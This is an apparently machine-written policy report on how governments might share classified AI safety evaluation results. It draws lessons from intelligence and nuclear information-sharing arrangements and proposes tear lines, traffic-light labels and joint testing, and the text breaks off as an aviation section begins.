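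The interruption was mild compared with 1946, when the United States cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain. Diplomacy seems to have ended the 2026 interruption within weeks. But according to The Indian Express, Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement would last.

### Did the Americans stop sharing results?

Politico reported a request to withhold models, but not that American agencies had refused to share their own test results with Britain. These are separate decisions, since a government could keep a model in the country for 30 days and still warn its allies about it on the second day.

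Some evidence suggests that cooperation on results survived the June block. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, about three weeks after the block ended and only a week after Moonshot AI released the model. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model and sharing the results exposed no American company's secrets, so the assessment is weak evidence of what CAISI would share about an unreleased Anthropic model.

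Other changes may have made American results harder for allies to get. The executive order classified the government's cyber benchmarking and provided for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", without mentioning foreign governments. In August Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press article carried by La Nación in November. The article also reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute their findings. An ally that had the American results but no access to the model couldn't check whether that had happened.

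None of this shows whether the two governments exchanged findings privately in September. The British government told Parliament in January that it gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It would have even less reason to describe findings that the United States had shared in confidence.

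## How do governments exchange classified information?

If American agencies told Britain in September 2026 what they had found in a new model, they probably used channels that the two countries built decades ago for military and intelligence secrets. Governments classify information when a leak could harm national security, and let only approved people see it. Allied governments exchange a great deal of classified information, under rules that cover each document from the office that writes it to the foreign official who reads it.

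### How much damage would a leak do?

An official who writes a classified report first gives it a level. In the United States a report is Confidential if a leak could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Britain has used Official, Secret and Top Secret since 2014. The level determines which safes and computer networks may hold the report and how thoroughly the government must vet its readers.

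A report's classification level depends on how much harm a leak could do, rather than how useful the report is. It also often depends on how the government got the information. Anyone on the shore may be able to see a warship, but a report that gives its position and names the admiral's secretary as the source could get her killed if it leaked.

### Five tests before release

An American official who wants to give a military secret to another government must satisfy all five criteria of the US National Disclosure Policy. The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) lists them:

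1. The release fits American foreign policy and security aims towards the recipient.
2. It fits American military aims. For advanced technology, this means that a leak wouldn't put the American position at unreasonable risk, whoever the recipient is.
3. The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
4. The United States will get benefits at least equal to the value of the information.
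5. The release includes only what the recipient needs for the stated purpose.

The third criterion covers both a government's intention to protect American secrets and its ability to do so. A signed security agreement is partial evidence of intention. Officials judge ability from embassy security assessments, CIA risk assessments, inspections and the country's past record.

A country with no secrets to trade can still meet the fourth condition, because the directive also counts the advantage to the United States of having a stronger ally.

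Only the organisation that produced the information may release it, and officials may not hint at a release before it is approved. They need a company's consent to pass on its trade secrets, unless legislation allows it. A committee can grant exceptions to the policy. During actual or imminent fighting, a senior commander can give information classified up to Top Secret to an ally in the operation and report it afterwards, because waiting for a committee could lead to deaths.

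### An agreement with Japan

A security-of-information agreement is a treaty or arrangement by which two governments promise to protect each other's classified information. Britain and Japan signed one in London in July 2013, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2013) gives its full text. The agreement's 22 articles set out how each government must protect what the other chooses to send, but none obliges either government to share anything. Governments still make such agreements, and the UK government (2026) has published one with Brazil.

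The two countries use different secrecy levels, so the agreement includes a table of equivalents. Britain then simplified its levels, and in October 2014 the two governments signed a new table, which appears in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol amending the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2014). Leaving out Japan's separate labels for defence secrets, it reads:

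| British level | Japanese level |
|---|---|
| UK TOP SECRET | KIMITSU |
| UK SECRET | GOKUHI |
| No equivalent: Britain protects it as UK SECRET | HI |
| UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | No equivalent: Japan protects it as HI unless Britain advises otherwise |

When two countries' classification levels don't match, the recipient uses the stricter one. This is safe but restricts access. For example, a document at Japan's lowest level becomes Secret in London, so fewer people there can read it.

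A clearance is a government's decision, after vetting, that someone can be trusted with secrets. Under Article 7, no official may see the other country's information "solely by virtue of rank, appointment, or a Personnel Security Clearance". The official's duties must also require it, a rule known as need to know. Before sharing anything, the sender must get an assurance from the other government that the proposed reader has the right clearance. Japan doesn't vet British officials itself, so it relies on British vetting to keep its secrets safe.

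Paper documents travel through government channels in two sealed envelopes or in an envelope inside a security pouch, and only the innermost envelope shows the secrecy level. Electronic documents need suitable encryption, and both governments must use computer systems that their own security authorities have approved. The recipient keeps a log of what arrives, which the sender may ask to see. Even translators need clearance. A government without cleared staff or an approved network therefore can't receive a secret warning quickly, even from an ally.

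### Who else may see it?

Under Article 6, the recipient may not release the information to anyone in a third country "without the prior written approval of the Providing Party". This third-party rule is one application of originator control, the principle that whoever produced information decides who else may see it. Article 6 also forbids the recipient to use the information "for any purpose other than that for which it is provided". The American disclosure policy forbids recipients even to tell a third country that they have the information.

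These rules make a government more willing to share, because it keeps control of what it sends. But they can delay warnings that concern several countries. If Japan combined a British report with its own findings and wanted to warn Australia, it would first need Britain's written approval to include the British part.

The third-party rule can also keep information from the people who supervise the agencies. If they can't see an original report, they can't tell whether an agency misread it. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* examines the rule in a 1961 security agreement between the United States and Britain, and calls it an obstacle to oversight and accountability.

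### If the information leaks

Article 18 requires the recipient to inform the sender "immediately of all losses or compromises, as well as suspected losses or compromises". The recipient must investigate, then report in writing what it found and how it will prevent another leak. Security officials from one government may visit the other's buildings, with its consent, to see how it applies the rules.

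The agreement provides for no fines and no court, and the governments settle disputes by consultation. Either government can end the agreement with at least 90 days' notice, but it must keep protecting the information it has already received. The main penalty for carelessness is that the other government may stop sending secrets.

### A report with a tear line

Often only part of a report needs to be secret. A tear-line report is a version with the sources and methods removed, so that more people may read it. The name comes from the practice of printing this version below a line where an official could tear the page. Here is an invented example:

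> **SECRET.** A source in the finance office of a hacking group reports that the group has bought passwords for the crane controls at three ports. Its leaders plan to stop the cranes on the night of 14 May.
>
> – – – – – – – – – – tear line – – – – – – – – – –
>
> **OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE.** Criminals may try to disrupt port cranes in May. Port operators should change all remote-access passwords by 7 May and make sure that staff can run the cranes by hand.

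The lower part leaves out the exact date because perhaps only six people in the group know it, and including it could let the group work out who had talked. A port operator can act on the warning without these details.

But the lower part is as hard to check as a one-line warning about an AI model. A foreign government that receives only this part can't tell whether two such warnings came from two sources or from one source whose report reached it by two routes.

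### Five Eyes: sharing by default

Under the National Disclosure Policy, an official has to justify sharing a secret, but the UKUSA agreement of 1946 made sharing the default for signals intelligence, which is information from intercepted communications. Britain and the United States agreed that their exchange would be "unrestricted on all work undertaken except when specifically excluded from the agreement". A government that wanted to exclude something needed the other's consent.

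This covered results at every stage, from raw intercepted messages to decrypted and translated ones. Either side could withhold its methods if its special interests required it, but it had to tell the other, so each side knew where it was missing something.

Such openness required similar security on both sides. The two governments adopted common rules, reproduced in NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946). Each country based its own regulations on these rules, but could vary the wording and scope. The governments later made the rules easier to update. According to NSA's *New UKUSA Agreement* (1955), an interim authorisation let the directors of NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, change certain appendices by mutual agreement, without approval from the boards above them, as long as they kept to the spirit of existing policy.

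The agreement was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the NSA, forming the group now called the Five Eyes. Britain and the United States had promised not to tell any third party that the agreement existed. GCHQ didn't officially acknowledge it until 2006, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*.

The five governments' default of sharing applies only to a particular subject. Britain and Canada promised to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports about AI, but choosing a secure route doesn't require either to send the other everything it learns about AI.

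### NATO: one policy for many members

NATO's 32 members follow one security policy with common minimum standards. If they relied on a separate agreement between each pair of countries, they would need 496 agreements. They also share a set of secrecy levels, from NATO Restricted to Cosmic Top Secret, and a NATO office inspects how members protect the alliance's information.

NATO (1972) allowed classified information to circulate within the alliance, to people who needed it, without the supplying member's permission, although the information still belonged to that member. This is much faster than asking permission each time the information passes to another country.

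A member also has to trust the security of every other member before it contributes anything. Countries can respond by keeping their most sensitive intelligence for smaller groups. Under the American disclosure policy, officials meeting with several foreign governments may disclose information only up to the highest level that all of them are allowed to receive, so inviting one more country can reduce what the others learn.

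### Twelve years without nuclear cooperation

Britain and the United States worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. British research in 1941 helped convince American officials that a bomb was feasible, and British scientists later joined the American project at Los Alamos. In 1943 the two governments agreed at Quebec not to give information about the project to third parties without each other's consent. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill privately agreed to continue full cooperation after the war.

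The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of the wartime exchange of atomic information between the United States and Britain. It kept information about making nuclear weapons from every foreign government. Most members of Congress didn't know about the wartime agreements because they were secret. The Act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, reportedly told Churchill years later that he would not have passed such a law if he had known. Congress was also alarmed by the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which had obtained atomic secrets from a British physicist.

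The law didn't stop other countries from building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952. By late 1957, Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch suggested that Soviet missiles could soon reach American cities. Sharing nuclear information with Britain was now less risky for the United States, and a stronger ally was more valuable.

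In 1958 Congress amended its atomic energy law to allow the exchange of weapons information, but an ally could receive design secrets only if it had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", and only Britain qualified. The two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July, and the United States later supplied a nuclear plant and fuel for a British submarine, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

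Scientists exchange much of the weapons data through joint working groups. Each group deals with one subject, such as explosives or a warhead's electronics, and brings together specialists from American and British weapons laboratories. They meet, visit each other's sites, exchange reports and sometimes run experiments together, while senior officials review the programme. In the late summer of 1958 the two sides began by describing their warheads to each other, and the Americans found that the British had independently solved some of the same problems.

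Specialists can question the data directly, which they cannot do with a tear-line report. The exchange is also easier to control than a general promise to cooperate, because each group has a defined subject and membership. Such detailed exchange is possible partly because only two countries take part, and both already know how to build the weapon.

The agreement's provisions on transferring certain equipment and material used to expire unless the governments renewed them, as they did in 2014. In a letter to Congress reproduced by The American Presidency Project, President Biden said that a 2024 amendment would remove the expiry date. The two governments signed the amendment in July, and it took effect on 14 November 2024, according to East Carolina University's library record for the *Agreement between the United States of America and the United Kingdom*.

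Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* reports that seven British MPs asked for a debate because they thought the indefinite extension violated both countries' obligations under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The amendment could pass in Britain without a vote unless either house of Parliament objected. An expiry date creates some uncertainty for the scientists, but it gives legislators a regular occasion to ask what their country is sharing and why.

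### A spy with a British clearance

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who fled to Britain in 1933 and joined its atomic research in 1941. He soon began passing secrets to the Soviet Union. He then went to the United States with the British team, worked at Los Alamos and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945.

British security officials had received reports that Fuchs was a Communist but cleared him anyway, partly because the project badly needed physicists. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance. Everyone had followed the procedure for foreign staff, but it couldn't correct a bad decision by the country that did the vetting.

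Fuchs confessed in January 1950, so he can't have been the reason for the 1946 Act. But his arrest helped end negotiations between Britain and the United States on a return to closer nuclear cooperation. The poor decision to clear him therefore contributed to a further delay of eight years.

### A source nobody else could question

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Germany passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but didn't let American intelligence officers interview him. The agency distributed almost a hundred reports based on his claims. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, used them at the United Nations to argue that Iraq was a threat.

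The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and concluded that he had made up the story. A presidential commission on American intelligence, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had failed to check him. Some CIA officers had doubted him before the war, but their doubts didn't reach Powell. Analysts overlooked a warning that another source, who seemed to support the claims, had been exposed as a fabricator.

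Lack of access was only one cause. The American agencies could have treated the reports as unverified while Germany refused an interview. Instead, they sent out so many reports from one man that his story looked better supported than it was.

### Secrets held too closely

The CIA learned in early 2000 that one suspected al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI, which could have looked for them in the United States, began its search only in late August 2001. Both men took part in the 11 September attacks.

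The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that American agencies restricted information too tightly. Officials could be punished for revealing too much, but not for failing to share. The commission recommended that agencies first write each report in a version that as many people as possible could read, then let those who needed more detail ask for it. This is close to making the tear-line version the normal one.

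No one can know whether earlier sharing would have stopped the attacks. But the two agencies belonged to the same government and needed no treaty to talk to each other, so a security-of-information agreement between two countries won't make their officials share if they have the same incentives as those agencies did.

### Secrets open to too many people

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret American documents on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023. Some described Ukraine's air defences, and others revealed what the United States knew about the private discussions of allies such as South Korea. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

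Teixeira had a Top Secret clearance and access to a secret network because he helped maintain its computers, but he had no need to read the intelligence on it. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had noticed him looking at material unrelated to his job but hadn't fully reported it. The leak came from weak enforcement of need to know, a rule that Article 7 of the British and Japanese agreement applies to officials of any rank.

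American agencies had widened access to secrets after 2001, and Teixeira's case doesn't show that they went too far. He didn't need the reports he opened, whereas the FBI agents who could have looked for al-Mihdhar needed the information about him. An agency can give more people the reports they need and still check who opens the others.

### What built trust, and what broke it

| Arrangement | How long it took | What each side contributed | What interrupted it |
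|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | Five years from the first exchange of codebreaking secrets in 1941 to UKUSA, and ten more to include all five countries | The Americans had broken Japan's diplomatic cipher and the British had broken Germany's Enigma; the other members added listening stations and staff | The United States cut the intelligence it gave New Zealand in 1985, after New Zealand refused entry to ships that might carry nuclear weapons |
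| NATO | New members gain access on joining, once they meet the security standards | Members contribute forces, bases and intelligence to a common defence | Allies restricted Portugal's access to nuclear secrets after Communists joined its government in 1974 |
| US–UK nuclear exchange | Wartime cooperation took about two years to settle; after the break, the full exchange took 12 years to return | Britain brought early research and scientists, then its own weapon designs; the United States brought far more money, materials and test data | Congress passed the 1946 Act; the Fuchs case helped to end talks on restoring cooperation |

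The Second World War sped up the first exchanges. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* describes how the US Army and Navy developed separate relationships with Britain and the Dominions during the war, before the governments set common terms for them. The people who signed UKUSA in 1946 had already worked together for years and had seen how their partners handled secrets.

Changes in law or policy interrupted these arrangements more often than leaks did. The Discord leak embarrassed the United States, but no Five Eyes member publicly stopped sharing because of it. A leak may do more damage to a partnership that governments are still negotiating, as the Fuchs case did, because neither side yet depends on it. But the public record probably understates the effect of leaks, since an agency that starts sending less has no reason to announce it.

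In both the codebreaking and nuclear partnerships, each side had something the other wanted. Britain regained access to American weapon designs only after it built a hydrogen bomb without them. A country with little to offer in return would have to persuade its allies that they benefit from its safety, which American disclosure policy accepts as a reason to share, or join an alliance like NATO, whose members have already agreed that they benefit from one another's safety.

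## How could classified exchange be adapted to AI evaluation results?

Governments could share AI evaluation results through the channels they use for military secrets, but they designed those channels for documents that they write, own and can keep secret for decades. An AI safety institute tests a model that belongs to a company, and the company may withdraw access if the institute shares its report too freely.

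Findings about AI also go out of date faster than most secrets. AISI's first results for Mythos Preview, for example, were out of date within weeks. If a result takes two months to approve, the developer may already have replaced the model it describes.

Institutes hire scientists for their skill in testing models, but those without a security clearance can't open a Secret report from another country. The most useful thing to share may be the test itself. To run a test such as Zero Energy, a foreign institute would need secure computers and a model to test.

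### Which members can already exchange secrets?

The Network's ten members form 45 pairs, and no single security agreement covers them all. At least 11 pairs have some arrangement for protecting each other's secrets. The Five Eyes alliance accounts for six, because it includes Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. NATO's security policy adds three by linking France with Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain and Japan have a 2013 agreement. The eleventh pair is Japan and the United States. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024) refers to a 1954 Japanese act on secrets connected with the two countries' defence assistance agreement.

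Eleven is a minimum, because other pairs may have their own agreements. None of these arrangements includes the European Union, Kenya, Singapore or South Korea. An arrangement for defence secrets or intercepted messages may not cover a science ministry's report on a commercial product, so lawyers would have to check each one.

### What Japan's new law changed

Japan's older secrets law covers defence, diplomacy, espionage and counterterrorism (Kyodo, *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes*). It protects only highly sensitive government information (Suzuki, 2024, *Establishment of a Security Clearance System in the Economic Security Sector*). A newer law, which took effect on 16 May 2025, protects less sensitive secrets about infrastructure and essential supplies. Jiji Press' *Japan Clears 18 Officials to Handle Economic Security Info* (2026) describes the newer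 law as an effort to bring Japan's information security into line with Western standards.

Asia Business Daily's *Only Those Who Pass Evaluation* lists AI among the sectors the law concerns, but the law covers only weaknesses in infrastructure, innovative technologies related to infrastructure, and information from foreign governments about protecting infrastructure. A British warning that a model can break into power companies would easily qualify. It is less clear whether a model's score on biology questions would qualify.

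Article 8 lets a Japanese ministry give these secrets to a foreign government or international body that protects them equally well. The Network has not announced a secure procedure, so the ministry would probably have to deal with each government separately. Article 10 lets ministries share secrets with companies that have cleared staff and secure premises, so a Japanese power company could, in principle, read the details of a British warning.

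The system has been slow to start. The Japanese Cabinet Office's first annual report on the law, *重要経済安保情報の指定及びその解除、適性評価の実施並びに適合事業者の認定の状況に関する報告* (2026), covers the period from the law's start to the end of 2025. In that time, agencies requested 217 background investigations, completed 18 clearances and certified no companies. The 18 clearances understate how many officials could handle the secrets, because agency heads could nominate uncleared staff until May 2026 and some officials already had clearances under the older law.

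The report also says that Japan's foreign ministry used the law to protect information about quantum technology that a foreign government had given it. The law can therefore already protect an ally's technical secrets.

### Five designs

Britain and Canada have announced they will use intelligence channels for sensitive AI reports, and a published proposal recommends dividing the Network into tiers. The other three designs below are hypothetical adaptations of existing practice.

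**Existing intelligence channels.** An institute gives its finding to its country's intelligence or cyber agency. The agency adds a classification marking and sends the finding over a secure network to its foreign counterpart, which decides who needs to read it. This could start immediately because the networks, rules and cleared readers already exist. But most of the Network's members are outside the Five Eyes. The finding may also stay with an intelligence officer who doesn't understand technical details, such as why a token limit matters, because the scientists who do understand them lack clearance.

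**An institute could write a tear-line report for every serious finding.** This is a version that many people can read, attached to the secret report so that nobody has to ask for it. American intelligence agencies already do something similar under *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. Most threat reports under originator control must include a tear line. If a report lacks one, another agency can request it, suggest wording and generally expect an answer within seven days, or 24 hours for an immediate threat. A refusal must include a reason, and the requester can appeal.

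This would let an institute send a good warning without waiting for somebody to simplify it, but the reader still couldn't see the evidence. The directive partly deals with this by requiring some reports to label a source's credibility as "undetermined" or "potentially credible". An institute could similarly say whether a second team had repeated the test. The American 24-hour rule applies to threats to Americans and their country, so allies would need to negotiate their own deadline.

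In their 2024 paper on the Network, Adan and colleagues proposed tiers of membership, with core places for countries that have established institutes or equivalent bodies. To share secret findings, the members would have to divide themselves by security instead. They would agree on a standard, let inspectors check who meets it, and send details to an inner circle of those members and warnings to everyone. Members with good security could then exchange details without waiting for the rest. The weakness is political, because Kenya might qualify for a core place by having an institute but still fail the security standard. It may then see little reason to keep writing test questions for a group that withholds the detailed findings.

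Institutes could test a model jointly in the country that produced it. The developer installs the model in a secure government building, and a partner country sends cleared scientists to run their own test there. The host checks their notes before they leave with the agreed results, and the model stays in the building. CAISI's agreements already allow testing in classified environments, though the published terms mention US government experts, not foreign visitors.

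The visitors can examine the evidence themselves, which American officers could not do when Germany refused to let them interview Curveball. But the host decides when visits happen and who is admitted. If the White House wanted a 30-day head start, it could schedule the visit for day 31. Testing also takes time. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, so ten such runs in a row would take almost 18 days. Belfield points out that evaluators can prepare better if they know when training will end, and partners could use that notice to arrange visits and clearances before the model is ready to test.

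Cyber response teams use the **Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)** to label messages by how far the recipient may share them. The protocol dates from 1999, and FIRST, an international association of such teams, standardised it in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. The American cyber agency CISA adopted the current version in November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*. In the table below, the first two columns follow FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, and the third is hypothetical.

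| Label | Who may see it | AI finding it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only | A developer's early worry about a model still in training |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A score that would reveal how good an unreleased product is |
| TLP:AMBER | Those people, and the organisation's clients who need to know | Advice for water companies before a model's release |
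| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | A fault in a test that several institutes use |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A published result |

A government doesn't need a clearance system to use these labels. For a team with national responsibilities, "clients" include the organisations it serves, so a national cyber team could pass an AMBER warning to hospitals without asking for further permission. Anyone who wants to share more widely than the label allows must get the source's permission.

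The Traffic Light Protocol relies on trust. It has no rules on encryption, and FIRST says it isn't a formal classification scheme, so it would be a poor way to send instructions for an attack. If the sender of a GREEN message doesn't define the "community", recipients should assume it means the cyber and defence community. A warning about biology could therefore go to thousands of network engineers without reaching biologists.

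### One finding, from the first hour to the thirtieth day

A combined system could use traffic-light labels for warnings, classified channels for details and a secure building for checking the result. The following timetable is hypothetical.

In a hypothetical case, AISI is testing an American model that its developer plans to release in eight weeks. In 7 of 10 attempts, the model breaks into a simulated water company through a previously unknown flaw in a common maintenance program and stops the pumps.

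| Time | What happens | Who decides | What could stall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | AISI declares the finding serious | The lead scientist, using criteria agreed in advance | The scientist wants more runs first |
| Hour 4 | A second team reads the transcripts and looks for faults in the test | The second team | Nobody suitable is free |
| Hour 6 | AISI tells the developer, CAISI and the maker of the maintenance program | AISI's director | A dispute about who may know of the flaw |
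| Hour 18 | The developer's time to comment ends | The developer on trade secrets, AISI on the warning | The developer refuses and no law allows an override |
| Hour 20 | AISI marks each part of the report | A security officer and a scientist together | They mark everything Secret to be safe |
| Hour 24 | All the other Network members get a warning | AISI's director | Washington asks for a delay |
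| Day 7 | Cleared readers in the inner circle get a fuller report | The British government, as originator | A partner has no cleared scientist to read it |
| Days 10–21 | Canadian and Japanese testers repeat the test in the United States | The American host and the developer | The host postpones the visit |
| Day 22 | AISI sends everyone an update | AISI, after hearing from the visitors | The teams disagree |
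| Day 30 | AISI publishes a notice | AISI's director | The flaw still has no repair |

The criteria at hour 0 should include the precursory capabilities that Pistillo and Stix proposed as early warnings. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that a shared list of these capabilities could also help developers agree on what counts as a warning sign.

The process is most likely to fail at the stage of getting the developer's consent. AISI's contract with the developer, agreed before the test, could let the company correct errors and remove trade secrets but not block a warning. If the company objected anyway, a minister would need a new law to overrule it, because AISI has no such power today. Because AISI wrote the warning, it could send it despite the objection, but it might then lose access to the company's next model. The US government could also press the company to object,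 and a British law would offer little protection against that pressure.

Mistakes in marking secret documents can delay a warning. In March 2026, Japan's independent inspector of secret records asked an intelligence agency to correct four documents, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. The agency had marked some pages as secret without showing which parts were secret, although those parts were easy to separate. Someone who needed a shareable version of such a page would have to identify the secret parts again.

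The first warning might read:

> **TLP:AMBER.** An AI model that is not yet on sale stopped the pumps at a simulated water company in most attempts. Nobody was defending the network. A second team has checked the records but not repeated the test. Water companies should disconnect remote-maintenance systems from the internet where they can, and practise running pumps by hand. This warning expires in 60 days unless AISI renews it.

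Kenya's national cyber team gets this text in the same hour as Japan's and can send it on to Kenyan water companies. None of the warnings describe the flaw itself, because the program's maker needs time to fix it.

The Canadian and Japanese testers use their own simulated water company, so that they don't repeat a mistake in AISI's. The model succeeds in only 2 of 10 attempts. AISI sends every country that got the first warning an update, which gives both results and explains that the second network was better protected. The American directive on tear lines similarly requires an agency to tell recipients when its view of a source's credibility changes.

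Suppose, as before, that attackers need 120 days to obtain the capability and a country needs 90 to prepare. A country warned on day 1 is ready 29 days before the attackers. If AISI had waited until the model's release on day 56 to warn it, the country would have been exposed for 26 days.

The notice on day 30 should go out by default, because otherwise a developer that kept postponing its release could keep the finding secret indefinitely. The maker of the maintenance program could ask AISI to leave out its name until it has repaired the flaw, but would have to give a reason and a date.

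### What the agreement would have to say

Such a system needs written terms before the first emergency. The terms suggested below are also hypothetical.

The agreement should let the developer keep ownership of its model, data and trade secrets, but treat the institute that ran the test as the originator of the result, with the right to decide who sees it. After a joint test, either institute could block the release of details, but could delay a warning by no more than 24 hours.

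The third-party rule could still protect transcripts and methods from **onward disclosure**, but warnings should come with standing permission to pass them to hospitals, utilities and other organisations that have to act on them.

**Regulation and procurement** are harder. A health ministry might reasonably stop buying a model after reading a secret report about it, but the developer couldn't contest evidence it hadn't seen. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how companies may voluntarily brief governments on new capabilities or early test results. They would have less reason to do so if foreign governments could use those briefings to exclude their products. A reasonable compromise would let governments take protective steps at once, such as disconnecting a system. They would have to show the developer the relevant evidence or repeat the test themselves before banning a product or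 excluding it from a tender.

Competition law matters because the institutes learn secrets from competing companies. If one company learned a rival's costs or release date through an institute, it could change its plans. The agreement should let an institute tell a company about a weakness that may affect its model, leaving out the rival's commercial details. Lawyers in each country would need to approve the procedure.

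A label won't protect a finding from a freedom-of-information request, and FIRST says its labels aren't intended to affect such laws. Before it receives anything, each member should therefore tell the others which of its laws would let it withhold a finding. Japan's economic secrets law lets officials show secret material to the board that reviews disclosure disputes, so someone outside the ministry can check a refusal.

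The **penalty for a leak** could follow the receiving country's law. In Japan, an official or contractor who leaks economic secrets they handle faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to five million yen, or both. A careless leak can bring up to a year in prison. The offence also applies outside Japan, although bringing a foreign official to a Japanese court would be difficult.

When a country leaks shared information, other governments usually stop sharing with it. The agreement should suspend only the detailed reports while the country investigates the leak. If the warnings stopped too, the country's hospitals would go without them because of an official's mistake.

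### Would secrecy hide bad science?

Independent scientists can't correct errors in a test if its details are classified. AISI disclosed the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, so outsiders could take it into account. If AISI had classified the whole report, a foreign minister might have seen only the score, with no mention of the router.

Keeping results out of the classified system wouldn't make them public, because developers and governments already withhold some of them. But classification can last for years. Japanese agencies protected 19 of their first 20 sets of economic secrets for an initial five years, the longest the law allows. Agencies must lift the protection early if the information no longer needs it, but that depends on someone noticing that it doesn't.

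I think the objection is persuasive for scores and test conditions, which become less sensitive once a model is on sale, but weak for working attack instructions, which can stay dangerous for as long as people run unpatched software. An agreement could require institutes to publish scores and conditions on a fixed date and let a few cleared scientists from outside government see the rest. These scientists could look for errors in the test that a security inspector might not recognise.

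### Would it shut out the countries with least capacity?

Secret channels would formalize existing inequalities between countries. Britain might get a 60-page report about a model while Kenya gets two paragraphs that it has to accept without being able to check them.

Two paragraphs on the first day would still help a country that now generally has to wait for a model's release. Kenya could also act on the advice about water pumps without reading the transcripts. The system would do harm if members used the secret channel as an excuse to publish less, since countries outside it would lose information they get now.

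A full clearance system may not be the best use of a poorer country's money. Even Japan, a rich country, has been slow to clear people under its new law. A country such as Kenya might spend less by getting a few scientists cleared for a particular visit, so they could join the test in the producing country. They could then tell their government whether they believed the result, even if they couldn't share the details. The host would have to agree to vet them, which it is not obliged to do.

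### Would the institute become an intelligence customer?

An institute that depends on intelligence agencies for information may start to study what those agencies care about. The Network's exercises covered privacy violations, fraud and weaker performance in languages such as Kiswahili. Intelligence officers have less reason to ask about these than about cyber attacks. In the United States, the NSA's director, rather than CAISI's parent agency, already decides which models the voluntary review covers.

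Institutes and intelligence agencies may also disagree about what to do with a software flaw. An institute wants the maker to repair it, but an intelligence agency might want to keep it secret and use it against an adversary. A developer may hesitate to give an institute its best model if it suspects that intelligence agencies will keep secret the flaws the model finds. In the timetable above, AISI therefore tells the program's maker at hour 6, before it sends anything through an intelligence channel.

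The institute could also keep its own budget, choose its own research and let its director send a warning without an intelligence agency's approval. These protections would be easier to maintain for traffic-light warnings than for Secret reports, because the intelligence agencies run the networks that carry the reports.

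## What does aviation teach about sharing safety information?

Civil aviation shares most of its safety warnings through unclassified channels. Its rules come from the Chicago Convention of 1944, a treaty with 193 member countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets detailed standards in the treaty's 19 annexes. Annex 8 covers airworthiness, Annex 13 accident investigation and Annex 19 safety management.

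A government can depart from an ICAO standard if it notifies ICAO that its own rules differ. The standard then binds that government only where it has declared no difference, according to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025). ICAO passes these notices on to other countries, so they at least know which governments don't comply.

### Who hears about a dangerous defect?

The State of Design is the country with jurisdiction over the organisation that designed an aircraft type, which for Boeing's aircraft is the United States. When another country first registers an aircraft of that type, it tells the State of Design. Annex 8 then requires the State of Design to send any general information it has found "necessary for the continuing airworthiness and safe operation of the aircraft" to that country. Brazil's *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness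 Information (MCAI)* (2022) quotes this requirement. The duty applies to every country that has registered the type, ally or not, and other members can ask for the same information.

The information often starts with an airline. Airlines and maintenance companies must report dangerous defects to the holder of the design approval and to the authorities, as the Croatian Civil Aviation Agency's *Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information* explains. If the authorities conclude that other aircraft may have the same defect, they issue mandatory instructions, usually as an airworthiness directive, which is a legal order to inspect the aircraft, repair it or fly it differently. A country that receives the directive can adopt it or decide on its own response. *Where can I obtain information about Alternative Methods of Compliance*, from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, says that a directive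 from the State of Design applies in the European Union unless EASA decides otherwise.

The duty does not cover maintenance manuals or many of a manufacturer's service bulletins. Brazil points out that manufacturers supply these on commercial terms, although many countries require airlines to follow them. Agreements between two countries can fill part of this gap. One clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Unsafe Condition and Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Actions Clause* requires the exporting country's regulator to send the service bulletins that a directive mentions.

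### What happens after a crash?

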